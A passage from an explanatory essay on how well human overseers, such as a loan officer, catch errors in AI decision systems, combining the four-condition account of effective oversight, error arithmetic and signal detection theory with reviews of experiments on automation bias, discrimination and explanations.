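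The "if and only if" claim is weaker than it looks. An officer has sufficient knowledge if she knows enough to reduce the risk, so officers with sufficient knowledge, power and the rest can be expected to reduce it. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness of "sufficient" on the ground that a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different amounts of knowledge and power. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough. A wider group of researchers adopted the four conditions at a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany. The seminar report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, records one working group's view that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a value judgement. The four conditions are more useful for diagnosis, since a bank whose oversight is failing can check each one separately.

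### Where authority and competence fit

An officer has authority only if she has causal power and can use it without penalty. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from real options that are unattractive. If a bank counts exceptions in an officer's appraisal, she keeps her causal power, because overruling is still a real option. They treat this kind of pressure as a possible threat to her intentions. For example, an overseer who has to file a report whenever she overrules, and doubts that she could justify herself, may let a wrong output stand.

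This makes the bank's fault look like the officer's. A manager who blames her intentions will look for a more conscientious officer when he needs to change the appraisal. The formula also makes her morally responsible for the refusal she was afraid to reverse, which seems harsh unless the people who designed the appraisal share the blame.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of their definition. A competent overseer is more likely to gain epistemic access, keep her self-control and use her power well, but they regard competence as something that helps her meet the conditions, not as a condition itself. A newcomer with little competence may still have epistemic access for one file, for example because a colleague left a note about the sick pay.

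A bank that checks only for authority and competence will therefore overlook the information on the officer's screen, her state on the day, and her aims. One problem with aims is role conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must invite the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the system that ranks them. These duties conflict when she can correct the unfairness only by inviting people who look less suitable. A loan officer whose bonus depends on few defaults faces the same kind of conflict when she checks refusals.

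The paper lists sixteen factors that may help or hinder an overseer and matches each to the conditions it probably affects. Only training is expected to help with all four conditions. Time pressure can weaken causal power as well as epistemic access, for instance if the overseer has only a split second to reverse an output. These matches are expectations, not measurements, and the paper says that some need considerable empirical research.

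The AI Act has gaps in the same places when measured against the four conditions. Sterz and colleagues find causal power, epistemic access and self-control in Articles 14 and 26, but little that corresponds to fitting intentions. They also note that Article 14(4) requires overseers to be able to interpret the system's output but does not mention its input. The mistake about the van buyer's sick pay is in the input, so an officer could interpret the score perfectly and still miss it.

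### How often the overseer has to be right

Whether overruling improves yes/no decisions overall depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, H the hit rate and F the false-override rate. Without an overseer, a share 1 − p of the decisions is right. She adds the wrong outputs that she corrects, which are a share pH of all decisions, and takes away the correct outputs that she spoils, a share (1 − p)F. Accuracy therefore changes by

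pH − (1 − p)F

and it rises only if

H/F > (1 − p)/p.

The table applies this to 1,000 loan decisions.

| Wrong outputs (p) | Hit rate (H) | False-override rate (F) | Errors before | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 10% | 50 | 30 | 95 | 115 |
| 5% | 60% | 2% | 50 | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| 1% | 60% | 2% | 10 | 6 | about 20 | about 24 |

If 50 of 1,000 AI outputs are wrong, an officer who corrects 60 per cent of the wrong outputs but spoils 10 per cent of the right ones more than doubles the number of errors. She corrects 30 errors but introduces 95, which raises the total to 115. At this error rate, she reduces errors only if the percentage of wrong outputs she corrects is more than 19 times the percentage of right outputs she spoils, and here it is 6 times as high. If she spoiled 2 per cent of the right outputs instead, the ratio would be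 30 and errors would fall from 50 to 39.

Now suppose the bank buys a better system that is wrong only 1 per cent of the time. The required ratio rises to 99, and the same officer, with the same hit rate and false-override rate, now does harm. In practice her rates would probably change too. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias is especially likely when a system works reliably, because it is then rational for people to attend to other tasks. Automation bias would lower her hit rate, though it might also lower her false-override rate.

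A bank can check whether overruling improves accuracy without knowing the hit rate. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) sets out the same accounting for a different problem, in which a method overrides the answer that got the most votes. It calls a corrected error a rescue and a right answer made wrong a regression, and accuracy rises when rescues outnumber regressions. For yes/no decisions, more than half of overrulings must therefore be right. In the table's first case, 30 of the officer's 125 overrulings are right (24 per cent), and in the second, 30 of 49 (61 per cent). The bank could therefore audit only the files she overruled. It can get some of the evidence without an audit, because applicants whose refusals she reversed get loans, and the bank can track how those loans perform as a group. The audit would not reveal how many wrong outputs she missed.

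The condition also compares the joint performance of the officer and the system only with that of the system alone, not with that of the officer alone. A poor system might get 300 of 1,000 decisions wrong, while an officer deciding everything herself would get only 100 wrong. Working with the system, she defers to it too often and has a hit rate of 60 per cent and a false-override rate of 10 per cent. Errors fall from 300 to 190, so her overruling helps, but the bank would do better to switch the system off and let her decide alone. Gaube and colleagues reserve the term "synergy" for cases in which the two together outperform either alone.

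### When one kind of error costs more

So far every error has counted the same, but a missed error and a wrong overruling can do very different amounts of harm. Let a missed error weigh k times as much as a wrong overruling. Overruling then reduces total harm if

H/F > (1 − p)/(kp).

Suppose all 1,000 outputs are refusals. A missed error denies a loan to someone who should have had it, and a wrong overruling grants a loan to someone the bank should have refused. If a missed error is five times as bad as a wrong overruling, the required ratio at p = 5% falls from 19 to 3.8. The officer who raised errors from 50 to 115 has a ratio of 6, so her overruling now reduces harm. Counting each wrong overruling as one unit of harm, the system alone causes 50 × 5 = 250 units, and with her overruling the total is 20 × 5 + 95 = 195. Her overruling reduces harm whenever a missed error is more than about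 3.2 times as bad as a wrong overruling.

An officer can also reduce errors but increase harm. The bank's accountants may think that a bad loan costs the bank twice as much as a lost customer, which makes k one half. The more careful officer, who cut errors from 50 to 39, then raises the harm from 25 units to 29. Her decisions are the same in both calculations, so the applicant and the bank can disagree about whether she is a good overseer even if they agree on all the facts.

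Choosing k is no easier in other fields. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov and colleagues, 2026) discusses medical tests, security alarms and storm warnings, which all turn a graded signal into a yes or no. The best cut-off depends on how people weigh missed dangers against false alarms, and the paper finds little guidance on where to set it.

### Knowledge and readiness to overrule

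The arithmetic shows which hit rates and false-override rates are good enough, but not what produces them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose to explain these rates with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity from response bias. A count of errors combines the two. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias is how readily she reports an error, given the evidence she perceives.

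We can picture each file as arousing some suspicion in the officer. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but a few wrong ones look fine and a few right ones look odd, so the bell curves of suspicion for wrong and right outputs overlap. She overrules whenever her suspicion passes a threshold. If she lowers the threshold, she catches more wrong outputs but also spoils more right ones. She can do better on both counts only if the curves move further apart.

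The usual measure of sensitivity is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, written d′. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formula, d′ = Z(H) − Z(F), where Z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With a hit rate of 60 per cent and a false-override rate of 10 per cent, d′ is 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.5. If the false-override rate is 2 per cent instead, d′ is 0.25 + 2.05, or about 2.3. The officer who reduced errors to 39 is therefore better at recognising wrong outputs than the one who raised them to 115, not just more cautious.

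Caution alone would do little for the less sensitive officer. If she raised her threshold until her false-override rate fell to 2 per cent, her hit rate would fall to about 30 per cent, and the 50 errors would still rise to 54. Even the best possible threshold would leave her with about 47 errors, because she would overrule only the ten or so most suspicious files. At a sensitivity of 2.3, the best threshold leaves about 35. (These figures assume two normal curves of equal width.)

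Knowledge raises an officer's sensitivity. If she learns what sick pay looks like on a payslip, or that the model handles couriers badly, she gets better at separating wrong outputs from right ones. Authority, pressure and incentives mostly change her threshold for overruling. An appraisal that counts exceptions raises it, as do the productivity targets that Gaube and colleagues mention, which reward people for accepting outputs quickly. More authority lowers the threshold, which leads to more spoiled decisions if the officer can't recognise errors well.

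Pressure can do harm that a bank would miss if it tracked only accuracy. Suppose the more sensitive officer becomes so afraid of her appraisal that she wrongly overrules only one correct output in 1,000. Her hit rate falls from 60 to about 22 per cent, but total errors rise only from 39 to 40, because she now makes almost no wrong overrulings. If a missed error counts five times as much as a wrong overruling, though, the harm rises from 119 units to about 197.

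How much evidence she should require before she overrules also depends on these weights. Many philosophers similarly hold that social and moral values should affect how much evidence a scientist requires before accepting a claim, and *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) suggests using signal detection theory to work out by how much. For the less sensitive officer, the best threshold produces a false-override rate of about 0.4 per cent if all errors count equally, and about 5 per cent if a missed error counts five times as much. A bank that wants her to protect applicants should therefore expect and forgive many more wrong overrulings.

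Benk and Miller found some support for the idea that knowledge and threshold vary separately. In their online experiment, 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, some of them with advice from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. People who knew more about such puzzles had higher sensitivity, but their threshold was no different. People who received a recommendation required less evidence to say a theme was present than people who worked without AI, though their accuracy was about the same. People who could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation had roughly the same threshold as those without AI.

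This evidence is indirect, because the participants were detecting themes rather than AI errors, and the knowledgeable ones were laypeople who were good at word puzzles. Benk and Miller conclude that expertise does not protect people from such shifts, but their experiment cannot show this for loan officers or doctors. It does suggest that training a loan officer might not change the threshold that the software has led her to use.

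### Checking a system that is better than people

Sterz and colleagues note the same irony in AI oversight that Bainbridge found in process plants. If the system judges loans better than the officer does, her disagreement with it would seem to be evidence that she is wrong.

The objection is correct if the officer simply decides every file again. Suppose she would judge 80 per cent of files correctly on her own, while the system judges 95 per cent correctly. If she overrules it whenever she disagrees, every final decision is the one she would have made anyway, so the bank gains no accuracy from the system it paid for. In 1,000 files, she makes 200 errors, while the system alone would have made 50.

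*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a similar case in lie detection. People who saw predictions from a model that was 90 per cent accurate were only 76 per cent accurate themselves. By the formula above, they must have reversed at least about 15 per cent of the model's correct judgements, even if they corrected none of its mistakes. According to the paper, people and a model together are unlikely to beat the model alone at this task, since people are poor at detecting lies. Drawing on several earlier experiments, Green concludes more generally that people's judgements about when to depart from an algorithm's recommendation are typically incorrect. Hit rates in practice have to be measured by experiment.

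To meet the accuracy condition, the officer needs to be right more often than not in the files where she overrules the system, but she does not need to be better than the system overall. Suppose that in 40 of the 1,000 files one payslip is far lower than the others, and that the system is wrong about 25 of these. She phones the employers of these 40 applicants, finds out why the payslip was low, and leaves the other 960 files alone. She can then correct those 25 errors without adding any, which cuts the total from 50 to 25.

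*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a real case of this kind among staff who screen reports of child neglect in the Pennsylvania county whose risk score Green included in his survey. Some of the scores the staff saw were miscalculated. They were more likely to overrule a score when it was badly wrong, which the paper attributes to the other information they had about the case.

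The officer's information advantage may not last. If the bank starts to collect employers' confirmations and feeds them into the model, her phone calls will no longer give her information the system lacks. When she has no extra information about a file, she should lean towards whichever is generally more accurate, her own judgement or the model's output. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models people who form their own view before seeing the AI's, finds that a bias towards accepting the AI's advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person. The bias helps more as people get better at telling good advice from bad.

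### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculations treat H as a fixed property of the officer, but her mistakes and the system's may have the same cause. If she learned to judge loans from files the system had already decided, she may be as likely as the system to overlook couriers' circumstances. The formula in *Beyond AI advice* multiplies the person's accuracy by the AI's, which is valid only if their errors are independent. In that case, an officer who judges 80 per cent of files correctly would catch 80 per cent of the system's wrong outputs. If they tend to make the same mistakes, she might catch only 20 per cent, and a test of her general lending skill would not reveal this.

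Errors can also share a cause. A fault that makes the system read sick pay as normal income may produce 30 wrong refusals in a month. An officer who understands one of them can search for the other 29 and have the fault repaired, which prevents further errors next month. The accuracy condition counts file by file, so it leaves out the errors she prevents.

Many decisions have more than two possible answers. The bank could lend the man 8,000 euros instead of 12,000, or charge him a higher rate. The officer may therefore recognise a wrong output and replace it with another wrong one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* counts these replacements separately because they leave accuracy unchanged. They can still matter a great deal to a borrower. If the right answer was a loan of 10,000 euros and the officer replaces a refusal with an offer of 9,000, the offer is also wrong by that count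 but far more useful to him.

The hardest assumption to defend is that everybody agrees which outputs are wrong. Langer, Baum and Schlicker extend signal detection from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones, and point out that somebody must first choose a standard of fairness. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (Jakob and colleagues, 2026) begins to apply the method to data on how people recognise discrimination, where earlier research had often used it only as a concept. Suppose the bank's system refuses couriers more often than salaried workers with the same income, because couriers default more often. An officer who thinks this unfair approves 20 of the refused couriers. If "wrong" means a poor prediction of default, she may have made 20 false overrides, but if it means unequal treatment of people with equal incomes, she has made 20 hits. Nobody can calculate her sensitivity until the bank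 or a court decides which standard applies.

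## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

Participants in the experiments below could overrule the AI without penalty, so if they missed an error, they probably either couldn't recognise it or didn't look.

Green based his doubts about human review partly on experiments he had run with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), the two asked online workers to read short profiles of real American defendants and predict who would miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. Workers who saw a risk score predicted better than those who didn't, but worse than the score alone, and they couldn't judge how accurate the score or their own predictions had been. They also responded to the score differently by race, tending to raise their estimates for black defendants and lower them for white ones. These were laypeople with a few lines of text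 to go on, so a judge might do better. Later researchers tested professionals.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment with 27 radiologists that the EDPS describes. The radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each image, they saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that each group graded correctly.

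| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally good when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that checked only those cases would conclude that experience hardly matters. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to choose the right category, but they were still wrong more than half the time. The lead author told RSNA, the North American radiologists' society, that he had expected wrong suggestions to influence the less experienced readers but was surprised by the effect on the very experienced ones. The 11 inexperienced radiologists had been reading mammograms for an average of five months, according to Diagnostic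 Imaging, a trade magazine.

Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow the AI when it wrongly suggested a higher, more alarming category. They scored 4.0 on the study's measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones. In a clinic, such errors would mean calling back more healthy women for further tests.

The radiologists in all three groups also departed from nearly one in five correct suggestions. Some of these departures may be ordinary disagreements over neighbouring categories, but they count as false overrides here. Combining the two columns at the experiment's error rate of 30 per cent gives an accuracy of about 71 per cent for the very experienced radiologists and about 62 per cent for the inexperienced. Only the very experienced radiologists would do better than the suggestions alone, and only slightly, since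 the suggestions were right 70 per cent of the time.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that these figures don't carry over directly to hospitals. The AI was simulated, and the experiment began with ten correct suggestions to make it credible. The experiment also compares each reader's results with correct suggestions to the same reader's results with incorrect ones, so the gap between the columns combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of incorrect ones.

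To measure the harm from wrong AI advice, researchers need to know how people perform without AI. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly protect against this. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports another simulation, with 223 healthcare professionals, in which correct advice helped greatly but wrong advice pushed accuracy below its level without AI. So some professionals gave up a diagnosis they would have got right unaided. The 11-point drop is serious but much smaller than the gap of 37 to 60 points in the mammogram table.

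### Bankers and recruiters with a discriminatory AI

A loan officer has more in common with the 1,411 bankers and human resources (HR) staff studied in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). The experiment, run by the European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether they would stop an AI from discriminating. The participants worked in Italy and Germany, and 44 per cent had more than five years' experience in their field.

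They first recruited 528 members of the public to play the applicants. Each applicant had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. Each also borrowed 100 points, worth 4.30 euros, which the researchers tripled, and then decided how many to pay back. The researchers therefore knew how every applicant would perform, including those the professionals later turned down.

The researchers used these data to train two kinds of AI system. The discriminatory kind, which they call "generic", used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an "interview" score taken from a questionnaire. It strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans. The "fair" kind left out gender and nationality, which made it less accurate. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), the conference paper on the study,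 reports that the discriminatory systems classified just over 91 per cent of applicants correctly, and the fair ones 84.5 per cent.

Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 decided without AI, 474 with the fair system and 477 with the discriminatory one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants performed. Those with an AI saw its grade for each applicant and a list of the characteristics it favoured. The researchers also told them whether the AI considered gender and nationality, and warned users of the discriminatory system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, which is a clearer description of a system's main fault than most loan officers will ever get.

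The warning made no measurable difference to how far the professionals followed the AI. They followed both systems equally, but not very closely. Even when the AI gave its strongest recommendation, grading one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The next table shows what they lost as a result.

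| | No AI | Fair AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers: points repaid by the applicants they chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid by the applicants the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| HR staff: sums solved by the applicants they chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved by the applicants the AI recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals chose applicants no better than chance, and having an AI didn't improve their choices. The second and fourth rows may overstate the AI's performance, because the researchers didn't test the systems on a separate set of applicants. The professionals also saw the same six facts as the discriminatory system and couldn't phone an employer, so they had no extra information to help them correct a system that predicted better than they did.

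Without AI, the professionals had mild biases. They chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54 per cent of the time, and were about 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an applicant from the other country. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the professionals' own preferences about applicants influenced their choices as strongly as before. With the discriminatory AI, they chose fewer Italians.

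The findings on gender are less clear. According to the conference paper, the discriminatory AI turned a bias in favour of women into a bias against them. In the detailed results of the longer report, Gaudeul and colleagues write only that it reduced the bias against men, and they find a bias against women among the male professionals. The shifts were probably small, since even the strongest recommendation moved choices only about five points from an even split. Small shifts can still matter to applicants if every bank in Italy uses the same system.

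The professionals followed the AI 55 per cent of the time, far less than if they had accepted its outputs without looking. The conference paper concludes that they showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. They overruled the AI often, but not selectively. In signal detection terms, their threshold for overruling was low, and they had little or no ability to tell a discriminatory system's recommendations from a fair one's.

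They also rated the two systems about equally fair. On a four-point scale, HR staff rated the fair AI 0.14 points higher than the discriminatory one, and bankers rated it 0.03 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. People who said they had relied on the AI did not follow it more than the others did, so a bank will learn little by asking its officers whether they rely too much on the system.

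Still, the experiment is a rather harsh test of oversight, because nobody had asked the professionals to keep the outcome fair. Their pay depended on performance, and the discriminatory system was the better guide to it, so for a bank interested only in repayment its recommendations were not errors. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the official summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The evidence supports this well for overseers whose only incentive is to pick the best performer. An overseer whose job is to look for discrimination might do better. In three experiments with a made-up diagnosis task, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings reduced the bias people adopted from an AI.

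### What the professionals said afterwards

The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants for an hour each and held workshops with seven professionals. The interviewees distinguished between their own biases, their employer's and society's. When their view of fairness conflicted with the company's interest, they generally put the company first. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one banker said. Others would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. Most of the interviewees didn't know whether their employer had any organised way to prevent discrimination.

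In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, these overseers lacked fitting intentions, at least towards the applicants. They had causal power, since they could decide with one click, and the researchers had told them about the bias. Better information about the system would make little difference to someone who thinks applicants' interests are not her concern. Thirteen volunteers can't show how common this attitude is among bankers, but their answers suggest why a warning about discrimination might change so little.

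The interviewees also believed that they were better than an AI at judging individual cases and "soft" qualities, such as how a candidate comes across in an interview. The experiment gave them no chance to show this, because they saw a one-word interview score and had no conversation to judge. Some said they would have needed a CV or details of the applicant's family and housing. One banker said that staff at her workplace may depart from the AI's suggestion if they have spoken to the customer and can justify their view. Participants also wanted to find out how their choices had turned out and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

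### When people and AI beat the better of the two

The professionals would have earned more by following the AI, and this is a common result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, people received the AI's input and then made the final decision, as a loan officer does.

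On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses came from decisions between fixed options, such as approving or refusing a loan. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better on average than the better of the two alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

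The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

One experiment used the same screens, pool of participants and AI accuracy for different tasks. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone were right 55 per cent of the time on reviews and 81 per cent on birds. People working with the AI were right 69 per cent of the time on reviews, which was worse than the AI alone, and 90 per cent on birds, which was better than either alone.

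In the bird task, reviewers caught most of the AI's errors. The AI would get 27 of every 100 images wrong, but only 10 final answers were wrong, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors, or 63 per cent. In the hotel review task, people must have changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Most people can compare a bird with a picture, but the text of a hotel review offers little evidence of whether the writer ever stayed there.

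This is a problem for oversight, because organisations usually buy an AI where it is better than their staff, and in those cases people and AI together tend to be less accurate than the AI alone. But that comparison matters less where the law rules out using AI alone. For a bank that must involve a person, the comparison with people working alone is somewhat reassuring, because where the AI was the stronger party, it raised people's performance by 0.74 standard deviations.

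The results also vary widely around the averages, and nearly all of that variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. The experiments cover tasks that researchers happened to choose. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of advanced AI, notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction, so the average loss may come mostly from the earlier experiments. Neither the presence of an AI explanation nor the type of participant made a significant difference, though Dratsch and colleagues found that experience mattered a great deal for radiologists.

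### Language models

The outputs in these experiments were mostly categories, grades or scores. A language model can also defend its answer in a paragraph that reads equally well when the answer is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that fluent and persuasive language may make people rely on AI even more. This is plausible, but none of the studies reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* tested it directly. To test it, researchers would have to give people the same wrong answer with and without the polished prose.

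Researchers have begun to test whether people catch language models' errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a model answered the questions it was confident about and people answered the remaining 122, which were difficult. The model's own answers to these were wrong on 76 and right on 46. With a form of help called Top-2 assistance, people were 17.4 percentage points more accurate than unaided people on the questions the model had right. On the questions it had wrong, they were 5.3 points more accurate, a gain that could be due to chance.

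People who saw the model's outputs adopted wrong answers more often than not. But the questions were hard, and accuracy was no lower than without help, so many participants would probably have been wrong anyway. The experiment is better evidence that people fail to correct a model's errors on hard questions than that the model misled them. That is still a problem for a bank that plans to let an AI decide the easy files and send the doubtful ones to an officer, because the bank is relying on the officer to get the doubtful files right.

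Experience seems to help here too. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 trainee radiologists on written cases, with risk estimates from a language model. The odds of automation bias were about 90 per cent lower among the more advanced trainees. With so few participants, the true effect could be much smaller. The trainees also read descriptions of images, not the images.

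Most trials with doctors measure only whether access to a language model improves diagnosis overall. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in 2024, doctors with access to GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, cites this trial alongside one by Everett and colleagues from 2026, in which doctors improved whether the AI gave its opinion first or second, but did not reliably outperform the AI alone. Two meta-analyses from 2026, by Wang and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, found that clinicians with a language model outperform clinicians alone on average on several diagnostic outcomes, but the effects varied widely and the studies had a substantial risk of bias.

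A doctor who follows a model that is usually right can improve on average without catching any of its errors. These trials are therefore better evidence about the models' quality than about oversight. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a more relevant randomised trial, in which doctors followed a language model's reasoning even when it was wrong.

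### Reviewers who had something to check against

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports an experiment in which people teamed with AI systems to answer quiz questions and improved on the systems' results, despite knowing much less. Alone, the participants got little more than a third of the questions right. The best AI on a team got about three quarters, and people and AI together got 81.7 per cent. People seldom overruled the systems entirely, since only 7.7 per cent of final answers differed from both AI responses. Much of their contribution came from switching to a better answer. When two systems give different answers, at least one must be wrong, so even a reviewer who knows little about the subject can see which answers need checking, whereas a loan officer who sees only one score has no such signal.

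In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the Los Angeles court in another favourable setting. When a person who is sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court staff must check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. Staff have about four minutes per case, and the files average 55 pages. The researchers audited 188 default judgments the court had granted and found that 4 per cent of the cases had defects that should have prevented judgment entirely, while another 10 per cent had defects that should have reduced the award.

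They then built an assistant from language models that checks each requirement and cites the lines in the file that support its recommendation. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0 per cent more accurate and 25.9 per cent faster than those who worked alone. The gains were largest for requirements that took a long search through the documents, where errors fell by up to 62 per cent.

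Part of this gain must come from following good recommendations. But the students could also check the recommendations, unlike the bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. The file contained a right answer for each requirement, and the assistant took the students to the page, where they could read a contract date and compare it with the claim. The bankers could not work out from their screens how many sums an applicant would solve. The staff in Pennsylvania who overruled miscalculated child-neglect scores also had other information about each case. The loan officer is somewhere in between, since she can verify that a payslip was low because of sick pay but not that the applicant will repay.

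### High error rates, small stakes and short sessions

Wrong outputs are far more common in these experiments than a bank would tolerate. They made up 30 per cent of the later mammogram suggestions and 62 per cent of the questions the language model passed on. Researchers need that many because an experiment with a system that errs once in 100 files would require thousands of decisions from every participant. But suppose only 5 per cent of suggestions were wrong, and the very experienced radiologists still rejected correct suggestions and corrected wrong ones at the same rates. They would get about 80 per cent of mammograms right, compared with 95 per cent for the suggestions alone. Both rates would probably fall as the radiologists came to trust the AI.

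The stakes were also small. The bankers in the European experiment earned an average of 4.40 euros from their choices, and the HR staff 6 euros. A real officer has more reason to take care over a refusal, because the applicant needs the van, but she also has a queue of files and an appraisal to think about. It isn't clear which matters more, so the low stakes could make the laboratory results too pessimistic or too optimistic.

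Twelve pairs of applicants or 50 mammograms are also too few to show what happens over months. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis use fixed written cases or structured tasks, which leave out the conversation in which a doctor gathers information. Participants have little time to learn where a system fails or to get bored. A loan officer who has used the same scoring model for a year may know that it scores couriers badly, provided someone has told her how the loans turned out. But after seeing thousands of correct outputs, she may also have stopped opening the payslips.

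## Experiments on explanations and other information for the overseer

An officer who still opens the file sees the refusal and whatever else the software shows her. Most of what providers call an explanation describes how the system reached its output, but she needs to know whether the output is right, and the description may not tell her that.

### What the screen can show

The experiments mostly test explanations that give each input factor a weight. Suppose a model puts the average applicant's risk of default at 8 per cent and the van buyer's at 20 per cent. The screen might break the 12-point difference into plus 9 for low income, plus 5 for a short time in his job and minus 2 for paying rent on time. A popular method called SHAP adds the factors to the calculation in different orders and averages how much the prediction changes when each is added. Another, LIME, makes many slightly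 altered copies of the application, runs them through the model and fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting scores. Both only approximate a model that is too complicated to read, as Fok and Weld (2023) point out in *In Search of Verifiability*, so the weights may be inaccurate. Even when "plus 9 for low income" correctly describes what the model did with the income on file, it doesn't show that this income was sick pay.

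A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "approved if monthly income were 400 euros higher". The software searches for small changes to the inputs that bring the score across the cut-off. Usually several changes would reverse the decision, perhaps including two more years in the job, so somebody has to decide which ones to show. Knowing that 400 euros would have made the difference would help an officer who already wonders whether the income figure is right.

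A confidence score is the model's estimate of the probability that its output is correct. Raw estimates are often too high or too low, so developers use past cases to adjust them until, say, outputs marked 80 per cent are right about 80 per cent of the time. Low scores could direct the officer to doubtful files, but not to the van buyer's if the wrong income makes him look like a clear refusal.

A bank can also use a model simple enough to read, such as a scorecard that adds 15 points for two years in a job and subtracts 20 for a missed payment. The officer can then redo the sum herself. But in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with a model's help and found that showing them how the model worked made them worse at correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected information overload.

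The software can show the underlying evidence instead of describing the model. For the van buyer, this means showing his payslips, with the low one marked. This requires the software to record which document each figure came from. Alternatively, it can set out the arguments for and against lending to him.

### Explanations beside wrong advice

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 experiment in which 220 American clinicians, nearly nine in ten of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for invented patients. They saw recommendations that supposedly came from machine-learning models, and one in three of these was wrong. Five specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient as a best choice (1 point), a fair choice (0.5) or a worst choice (0), and clinicians received the points for the drug they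 chose. The table gives their average scores when the recommendation was wrong.

| What the clinicians saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
| Wrong recommendation, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong recommendation, with an empty explanation (that it was "based on" diagnosis codes) | 0.311 |
| Wrong recommendation, with four facts from the patient's history | 0.262 |
| Wrong recommendation, with relevant prescribing rules | 0.327 |

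The score was lowest, at 0.262, when the wrong advice came with the four facts, which were short and easy to read. This was significantly below the score without advice. Wrong advice alone gave a score of 0.298, but the confidence intervals of the two figures overlap widely, so it is unclear whether the four facts made the wrong advice more harmful. The results suggest that wrong advice did harm and that these explanations did not reliably prevent it.

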